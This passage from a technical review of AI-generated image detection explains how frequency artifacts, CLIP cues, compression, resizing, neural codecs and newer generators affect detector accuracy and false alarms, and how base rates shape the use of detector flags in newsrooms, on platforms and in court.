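How strongly a detector responds to the decoder also depends on how it was trained and which layer's features it uses. In Pandey's tests, classifiers trained on generated images flagged 15% to 25% of reconstructed photos. Classifiers trained on reconstructions flagged 50% when they used the final layer of DINOv3 and 98% with its middle layers.

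Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues note in *TGIF2* (2026) that such detectors can flag authentic photographs that a generative model has merely processed. Detectors can also miss edited images. Nebioglu and colleagues found that most detectors of inpainted images fall close to chance when the unedited areas lack the decoder's trace. In their review *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), Jia, Yuan and colleagues write that a detector may recognise one production pipeline more reliably than synthetic origin itself.

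### What CLIP-based detectors respond to

Detectors built on CLIP may depend less on faint pixel patterns. In *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP*, Willi, Mathys and Graber (2026) looked for visual qualities that correlate with these detectors' scores. They collected real photographs, used four recent diffusion models to generate counterparts from descriptions of the photographs, and trained a linear classifier on CLIP's embedding of each image.

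To give names to possible cues, they wrote 168 pairs of opposite phrases, such as "sharp detail" and "blurry detail". CLIP represents phrases and images as vectors in the same space, so each pair defines a direction:

$$v_q=\frac{t_q^+-t_q^-}{\|t_q^+-t_q^-\|},\qquad c_q=e\cdot v_q$$

Here $t_q^+$ and $t_q^-$ are the vectors for the positive and negative phrases, $e$ is the vector for the image, and $c_q$ measures how much closer the image is to the positive phrase than to the negative one. Willi and colleagues correlated these values with the detector's scores separately for real and generated images, then averaged the two correlations. This prevents a general difference between the two groups from creating a correlation by itself.

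Images with higher synthetic scores tended to have clean framing (a correlation of 0.33), clean rendering in low light (0.31) and high clarity (0.26). Lower scores were associated with the texture of instant film (0.30), a documentary look (0.22) and legible text (0.20). The detector tended to score polished pictures as more synthetic than messy ones. But even the strongest correlation corresponds to only about 11% of the variation in scores, so none of these qualities alone explains the scores.

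A classifier restricted to the 168 named cues reached an AUC of 0.834, compared with 0.921 for the full detector, so the cues cover much, but not all, of the useful information. They also don't cleanly separate appearance from frequency, because an image that scores high on "clean" or "clear" in CLIP may also lack sensor noise and therefore have less power at high frequencies.

The cues changed with the training data. Willi and colleagues trained a second detector on an older collection of mostly GAN images, and its cue profile had a correlation of 0.008 with the first detector's. The diffusion-trained detector had an AUC of 0.094 on the older collection, which means it usually rated the generated images as more real than the photographs. It had learned how recent diffusion images differ from one set of photographs, and that difference was reversed for GAN images.

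Willi and colleagues stress that a correlation between a cue and the detector's score doesn't prove that the detector uses the cue. Clean framing may occur alongside something else that affects the score.

### How to show that a detector uses an artifact

Stronger evidence would come from removing the artifact and comparing the result with a control that does similar damage. For spectral peaks, the control images would have equally large holes between the grid points. The effect on the detector's score $s$ is then

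$$\Delta=\mathbb E\big[s(x_{\text{control}})-s(x_{\text{removed}})\big]$$

A clearly positive $\Delta$ means that losing the peaks affects the detector more than losing neighbouring frequencies. Using scores instead of detection rates also reveals changes that don't cross the threshold.

The reverse test adds the artifact to real photographs, at the strength found in generated images. If the detector's score rises with the strength of the added peaks, the detector responds to them even when no other trace of a generator is present. Grommelt and colleagues used this approach with FFHQ, adding JPEG compression instead of peaks. Reconstructing a photograph is a weaker version of the test because it adds peaks, removes noise and smooths texture at once.

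Pandey separated the last of these effects during training. Each photograph appeared in its original form, as a reconstruction labeled fake, and as a blurred copy labeled real. The strength of the blur was chosen to cause the same pixel error as the reconstruction. Classifiers trained without the blurred copies labeled 13% to 40% of degraded photographs as fake, which suggests that they had partly learned to treat smoothness as a sign of synthesis.

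If a detector retrained on images without peaks is just as accurate, the peaks weren't necessary, but the original detector may still have used them. Any of these tests also needs images from several generators. Mandelli and colleagues would have concluded that Corvi2023 doesn't rely on peaks at all if they had tested only Leonardo AI images, and that it relies on them almost completely if they had tested only Flux.1 images.

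## Does the evidence survive compression, resizing and new generators?

Frequency traces are clearest in a file that comes straight from the generator, but most people receive a copy that an app or website has shrunk and compressed. These changes make synthetic images harder to recognise, and so does a generator newer than the detector, which is often the case. Detection is also harder because many photographs now pass through neural networks that can leave the same traces.

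### What ordinary processing does to a spectrum

JPEG compression removes faint patterns by rounding. It divides each DCT coefficient $C$ of an 8-by-8 block by a step size $q$, rounds the result, and multiplies by $q$ again:

$$\hat C=q\cdot\mathrm{round}(C/q)$$

Any coefficient smaller than half a step becomes zero, and the steps are generally larger for fine detail. With the standard brightness table at quality 75, the step is 8 for a block's average and 50 for its finest diagonal detail. A checkerboard that alternately brightens and darkens pixels by $A$ levels gives that finest coefficient a value of about $6.6A$. In a smooth area, the checkerboard therefore vanishes completely unless $A$ is at least 3.8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

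Compression also adds peaks at multiples of 1/8 cycle per pixel, the same frequencies where a decoder that upsamples eightfold leaves them. After strong compression, a peak at one of these frequencies is weak evidence that a generator made the image.

Resizing moves peaks, and shrinking also erases some of them. An image reduced to half its width and height can represent only frequencies up to 1/4 cycle per original pixel. Of the 63 false peaks that an eightfold decoder can leave, eight lie below that limit and 16 lie exactly on it. The other 39 disappear if the software filters the image before shrinking it, and otherwise alias to lower frequencies. Enlarging an image adds a pattern. With linear interpolation, a pixel halfway between two old ones is their average, so its random noise has half the variance, and the noise strength varies periodically across the image.

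Blurring removes the spectral tail, including any rise at the end of the spectrum, but peaks at lower frequencies can survive. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of one pixel leaves about 54% of the power at 1/8 cycle per pixel but less than 0.1% at the Nyquist frequency.

In 2023, Corvi and colleagues blurred, sharpened, resized and JPEG-compressed Stable Diffusion images, using three resizings and three compression levels. The autocorrelation of the residuals had a clear regular pattern before processing. In most of the processed versions, the result was hard to match to the original pattern, and strong compression hid the pattern completely. *CO-SPY* (2025) similarly reports that high-frequency differences between the averaged spectra of 500 real and 500 synthetic images shrank greatly after compression.

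### How detectors cope with processing

Losing a trace affects only detectors that depend on it. In *Is JPEG AI going to change image forensics?*, Cannas, Mandelli and colleagues (2024) measured how JPEG compression affects published detectors at their usual thresholds. The table gives the share of synthetic images that each detector missed.

| Detector | Original files | JPEG quality 95 | JPEG quality 75 |
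|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | 2% | 95% | 100% |
| Gragnaniello's detector | 54% | 73% | 84% |
| Corvi2023 | 46% | 48% | 37% |
| UnivFD | 15% | 24% | 33% |
| Mandelli and colleagues' 2024 detector | 15% | 22% | 32% |

NPR compares neighbouring pixels to find traces of upsampling. Compression at quality 95 is nearly invisible, but it made NPR label almost every image real. UnivFD, which uses CLIP's features, was affected much less. Corvi2023 missed fewer generated images at quality 75 than before compression, but its false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7%. The detectors were tested on different images, so the rows show how compression affected each detector but can't be used to rank them.

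*Self-Supervised AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) found that training the NPR detector on compressed and blurred images made it much more robust to compression and blurring, but less accurate on clean and shrunken images.

Whether spectra or pixels are the more robust input depends on how the image was altered. Bergmann, Moussa and colleagues trained the same type of network on spectra and on pixels to recognise photographs that a neural network had compressed (*Frequency-Domain Analysis of Traces for the Detection of AI-based Compression*). The spectral version's accuracy collapsed as soon as the images were shrunk, and blurring erased most of its evidence, while the pixel version still found usable traces. The spectral version did better on images with added noise or JPEG compression.

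Large pretrained vision models can avoid much of this damage by relying on broader cues. *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2026) describes a DINOv3-based detector whose accuracy stayed fairly stable under resizing and JPEG compression down to quality 55, with almost no false alarms. The detector was also largely insensitive to traces left by an autoencoder alone.

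Photographing a displayed image makes a fake harder to detect, because the camera replaces the file's fine structure with its own. A review by Jia and colleagues includes a comparison of detectors on re-digitized fakes. FreDect, which classifies spectra, recognised 46% of them, and FreqNet, which learns frequency cues, recognised 38%. Detectors that take other approaches also missed most of the fakes. UnivFD recognised 36%, and DIRE, which measures how well a diffusion model can reconstruct an image, recognised 1%.

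### Generators released after the detector

Ricker and colleagues found in 2022 that detectors trained on GANs missed most diffusion images when set to a low false alarm rate. The same problem recurs with each generation of diffusion and commercial models. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) reports the average AUC of an existing DINOv3 detector and of its own, SaySee, on generators grouped by release date.

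| Generator released | Number of generators | DINOv3 detector | SaySee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 or earlier | 18 | 0.992 | 0.998 |
| 2023 | 6 | 0.989 | 0.999 |
| 2024 | 11 | 0.944 | 0.992 |
| First half of 2025 | 13 | 0.937 | 0.986 |
| Second half of 2025 | 14 | 0.882 | 0.964 |
| 2026 | 5 | 0.788 | 0.950 |

Even SaySee, which has a high AUC, missed a larger share of synthetic images in the latest collections than in standard ones. At one fixed threshold, its detection rate fell from 96.9% to 76.5%, and the share of real images it wrongly flagged rose from 0.2% to 1.5%.

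A frequency-based detector's performance may decline less than that of other detectors and still be worse overall. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) retrained several detectors on the same images. One of them, SPAI, learns the spectrum of photographs. The newest generators in its test include Midjourney v7, GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana Pro.

| Detector | AUC, all 33 generators | AUC, 14 released after December 2024 |
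|---|---|---|
| SPAI (spectral) | 0.822 | 0.825 |
| RINE | 0.856 | 0.837 |
| DINO-MAC | 0.915 | 0.856 |
| B-Free | 0.916 | 0.888 |
| FOX (the paper's own detector) | 0.961 | 0.934 |

SPAI's steady result fits Karageorgiou and colleagues' argument that the spectra of real photographs are a stable reference. But every other detector in the table still did better on the newest generators.

In *REALIS* (2026), a dataset for studying detection, detectors averaged an AUC of about 0.86 on the ordinary test images and about 0.75 on images from a separate "Expert" group of generators. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain this gap, because within the ordinary images, detectors did no better overall on generators from their training data than on unfamiliar ones.

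Results at a fixed false alarm rate can be much worse than AUCs suggest. In *LAION-Mobile*, von Stryk and Keuper (2026) tested eleven published detectors and their own variant of one of them, without retraining, on images from NTIRE 2026, a competition that combines 42 generators with 36 kinds of processing. The detectors included NPR, UnivFD and AIDE, which uses DCT coefficients to select parts of an image. None caught more than 13.5% of the synthetic images at a false alarm rate of 5%, or more than 3.8% at a rate of 1%, compared with the 5% and 1% that guessing would catch.

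### Fakes that people have shared

Most test collections contain images that someone generated for the test or posted openly as AI art. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WildAIGC-Bench*, instead collected 600 generated or edited images that had circulated online, mostly through news reports and fact-checks, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. They did not use a detector to choose the images. The table shows results for some of the 24 systems they tested, with posts cropped to the picture.

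| System | AI images flagged | Photographs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE (uses DCT coefficients) | 21.3% | 12.4% |
| DDA | 37.7% | 8.5% |
| B-Free | 36.3% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 40.5% | 1.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.3% | 3.1% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 60.0% | 1.6% |

All ten specialized visual detectors did worse on this benchmark than on eight older ones. B-Free's balanced accuracy, for example, fell from an average of 86.9% to 66.6%. For 37% of the AI images, at least three quarters of all the systems output "real".

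The general-purpose models at the bottom of the table don't rely on pixels alone. Kimi-K3 rejected a picture of the burning Hollywood sign partly on the grounds that the sign had survived the fire. Among posts that Yu and colleagues cropped, removing the surroundings lowered GPT-5.6-sol's detection rate from 61.9% to 34.1%, since these sometimes included a watermark or a revealing caption. Some of the images may also have been in the models' training data.

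Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, tested detectors on images from X, where users add corrections called Community Notes to misleading posts. Both specialized detectors and vision-language models performed steadily worse as generators improved.

Small edits are especially hard to detect. For 17 of the 20 pairs of original and edited images in *WildAIGC-Bench*, most systems accepted both versions as real. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a study of labels for AI content on social media, also found that its detector performed worse on partial edits than on fully generated images.

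People can also reduce frequency traces deliberately, so a normal-looking spectrum doesn't show that an image is real.

### Photographs with a generator's traces

Some photographs have decoder peaks because a neural network compressed them. HiFiC, a neural compression method, encodes a photograph as a small grid of numbers and rebuilds it with a GAN generator. In 2023, Bergmann and colleagues averaged the spectra of 45 photographs before and after HiFiC compression and found new peaks at multiples of 1/16 cycle per pixel. Stronger compression made most of the peaks higher. A second pattern, pairs of nearby peaks, appeared mainly in smooth areas.

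JPEG AI, a neural compression format that became an international standard in February 2025, has made false detections a practical concern. Cannas and colleagues found peaks in the averaged spectra of JPEG AI images that resembled those of synthetic images but were less pronounced. They then measured how often detectors flagged real images as synthetic. Compression to 0.25 bits per pixel reduces a color image to about a hundredth of its uncompressed size, which is normally 24 bits per pixel.

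| Detector | Original files | JPEG AI, 1 bit per pixel | 0.5 bits | 0.25 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | 13% | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Mandelli and colleagues' 2024 detector | 16% | 32% | 61% | 78% |
| Gragnaniello's detector | 3% | 8% | 38% | 86% |
| Corvi2023 | 0% | 0% | 3% | 52% |
| UnivFD | 2% | 4% | 8% | 19% |

Unlike ordinary JPEG, which mostly causes detectors to miss fakes, JPEG AI causes them to label real photographs as fake. Standard quality measures remained high, so poor image quality doesn't explain these false alarms. Cannas and colleagues also retrained Mandelli's detector with JPEG AI versions of a fifth of its training images. At 0.25 bits per pixel, its false alarm rate fell from 78% to 41%, still far above the 15% for original files.

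Neural codecs and latent diffusion models both end with a decoder that enlarges a small grid of values. This upsampling can leave peaks in the spectrum whether the values describe a real scene or an invented one. An AI upscaler also enlarges a grid with learned filters, so it can leave similar peaks in a genuine photograph. Denoising doesn't require enlargement and shouldn't create such peaks by itself, but it removes sensor noise, so the image has less fine detail, as a decoder's output does.

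Modern phones use neural networks to remove noise and combine several exposures. *Deepfakes* (2025), a position paper, argues that phones now compute photographs instead of just recording them. It reports that most detectors became much less accurate on iPhone images in RAW format. However, those images also differ from typical web photographs in compression and size, so phone processing may not be the only cause.

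Detectors can flag real photographs as AI-generated simply because the photographs are uncompressed. *Scaling Up AI-Generated Image Detection with Generator-Aware Prototypes* (2025) reports that NPR flagged 94% of the real photographs in the Synthbuster collection and SAFE flagged 85%, compared with 7% for UnivFD. These photographs are normally uncompressed, so NPR and SAFE may have treated compression as a sign that a photograph is real. Grommelt and colleagues found the same shortcut in other detectors.

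The largest test on phone photographs doesn't show how much phone processing contributes to false alarms. Von Stryk and Keuper ran their twelve detectors on 9,115 photographs and found false alarm rates from 17% to 91%. They had set each detector's threshold on NTIRE's images, at the point where the share of fakes it missed equaled the share of real images it wrongly flagged. The best AUC on those images was 0.62, and a detector with that AUC flags roughly 40% of NTIRE's real images at such a threshold. UnivFD's rate of 39% on phone photographs therefore isn't clear evidence that phone processing causes its false alarms. With a threshold based on older GAN images, its rate was 0.2%.

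The photographs also come mostly from older phones. Only 212 of the 935,399 images in the full collection came from phones released in 2021 or later, and at least 41% came from phone models without neural processing. Whether the newest phones cause more false alarms remains largely untested.

### How many flagged images are synthetic?

Even a detector with few false alarms can be wrong about most of the images it flags if synthetic images are rare. Suppose a platform receives a million images, 1% of them synthetic, and its detector catches 90% of the synthetic images and wrongly flags 5% of the real ones. It flags 9,000 synthetic images and 49,500 real ones, so only about 15% of the flagged images are synthetic. If the detector still caught 90% of the synthetic images, lowering the false alarm rate to 1% would raise that share to 48%, and lowering it to 0.1% would raise it to 90%.

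Bayes' rule gives the general result. If $\pi$ is the share of synthetic images before the test,

$$\frac{P(\text{synthetic}\mid\text{flag})}{P(\text{real}\mid\text{flag})}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{\text{detection rate}}{\text{false alarm rate}}$$

In the example, a flag multiplies the odds that an image is synthetic by 90/5 = 18, which turns odds of 1 to 99 into 18 to 99. If an editor already put the probability that the image was synthetic at 50%, the same flag would raise it to 95%.

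B-Free's results on *WildAIGC-Bench* give a more realistic estimate. If 1% of images were synthetic, about 10% of the images B-Free flagged would be synthetic. If the editor thought an image had a 50% chance of being synthetic, a negative result would lower that only to about 40%.

### In a newsroom, on a platform and in court

In a newsroom, a suspicious spectrum is a reason to investigate. Jia and colleagues write that a detector's score may be enough to prioritize an image for review but is far too weak to support a public accusation. Yu and colleagues accepted an image as AI-made only when they had evidence about that particular image, such as the creator's disclosure, the original photograph, a visible generation mark or a published investigation. In one of their cases, someone submitted a photograph to prove that a fire hazard had been removed, but the original showed two parked vehicles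 that were missing from the submitted version. None of the 24 systems distinguished the submitted version from the original.

Editors also have to check whether a real photograph shows what its caption claims, because a detector can correctly identify the photograph as genuine without testing the caption. Chrysidis and colleagues classified about 66,000 pairs of notes and image posts from X, all of which users had marked as potentially misleading. Genuine pictures in a misleading context made up 60%, and AI-generated images made up 16%.

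A platform can use detector scores to decide which images people should check first. Speed matters because AI-generated images on X typically received their first note almost 12 hours after posting. Automatic labels need more caution because of the base rate. *Unspectacular Feed* used a detector only to supplement creators' disclosures, and chose it after earlier comparisons had raised concerns about false alarms. Combining two detectors doesn't necessarily solve the problem. When Yu and colleagues flagged an image if either of two detectors did, the extra false alarms often outweighed the extra detections.

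An analyst may have to explain and defend a result in court. Bergmann, Brand and Riess (2025), in *Three Forensic Cues for JPEG AI Images*, argue that this is difficult with a neural network because its decisions are hard to inspect, and propose calculations that an analyst can check step by step. One uses the traces left when JPEG AI rounds the values that encode an image. Ordinary image generation doesn't include this rounding, so the traces help to distinguish a compressed photograph from a synthetic image.

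A spectral peak has the same advantage, because an analyst can show where it lies and how far it rises above its surroundings. The analyst would also need to rule out compression, resizing, upscaling and editing before calling it evidence of generation, and to know how often photographs with the same processing history produce such a peak. A signed record of the file's edits can supply part of that history, though Jia and colleagues note that it can't show steps nobody recorded. Without that history, the analyst can say that the peak is consistent with a neural decoder, but not whether the decoder belonged to an image generator, an editing tool or a compression format.
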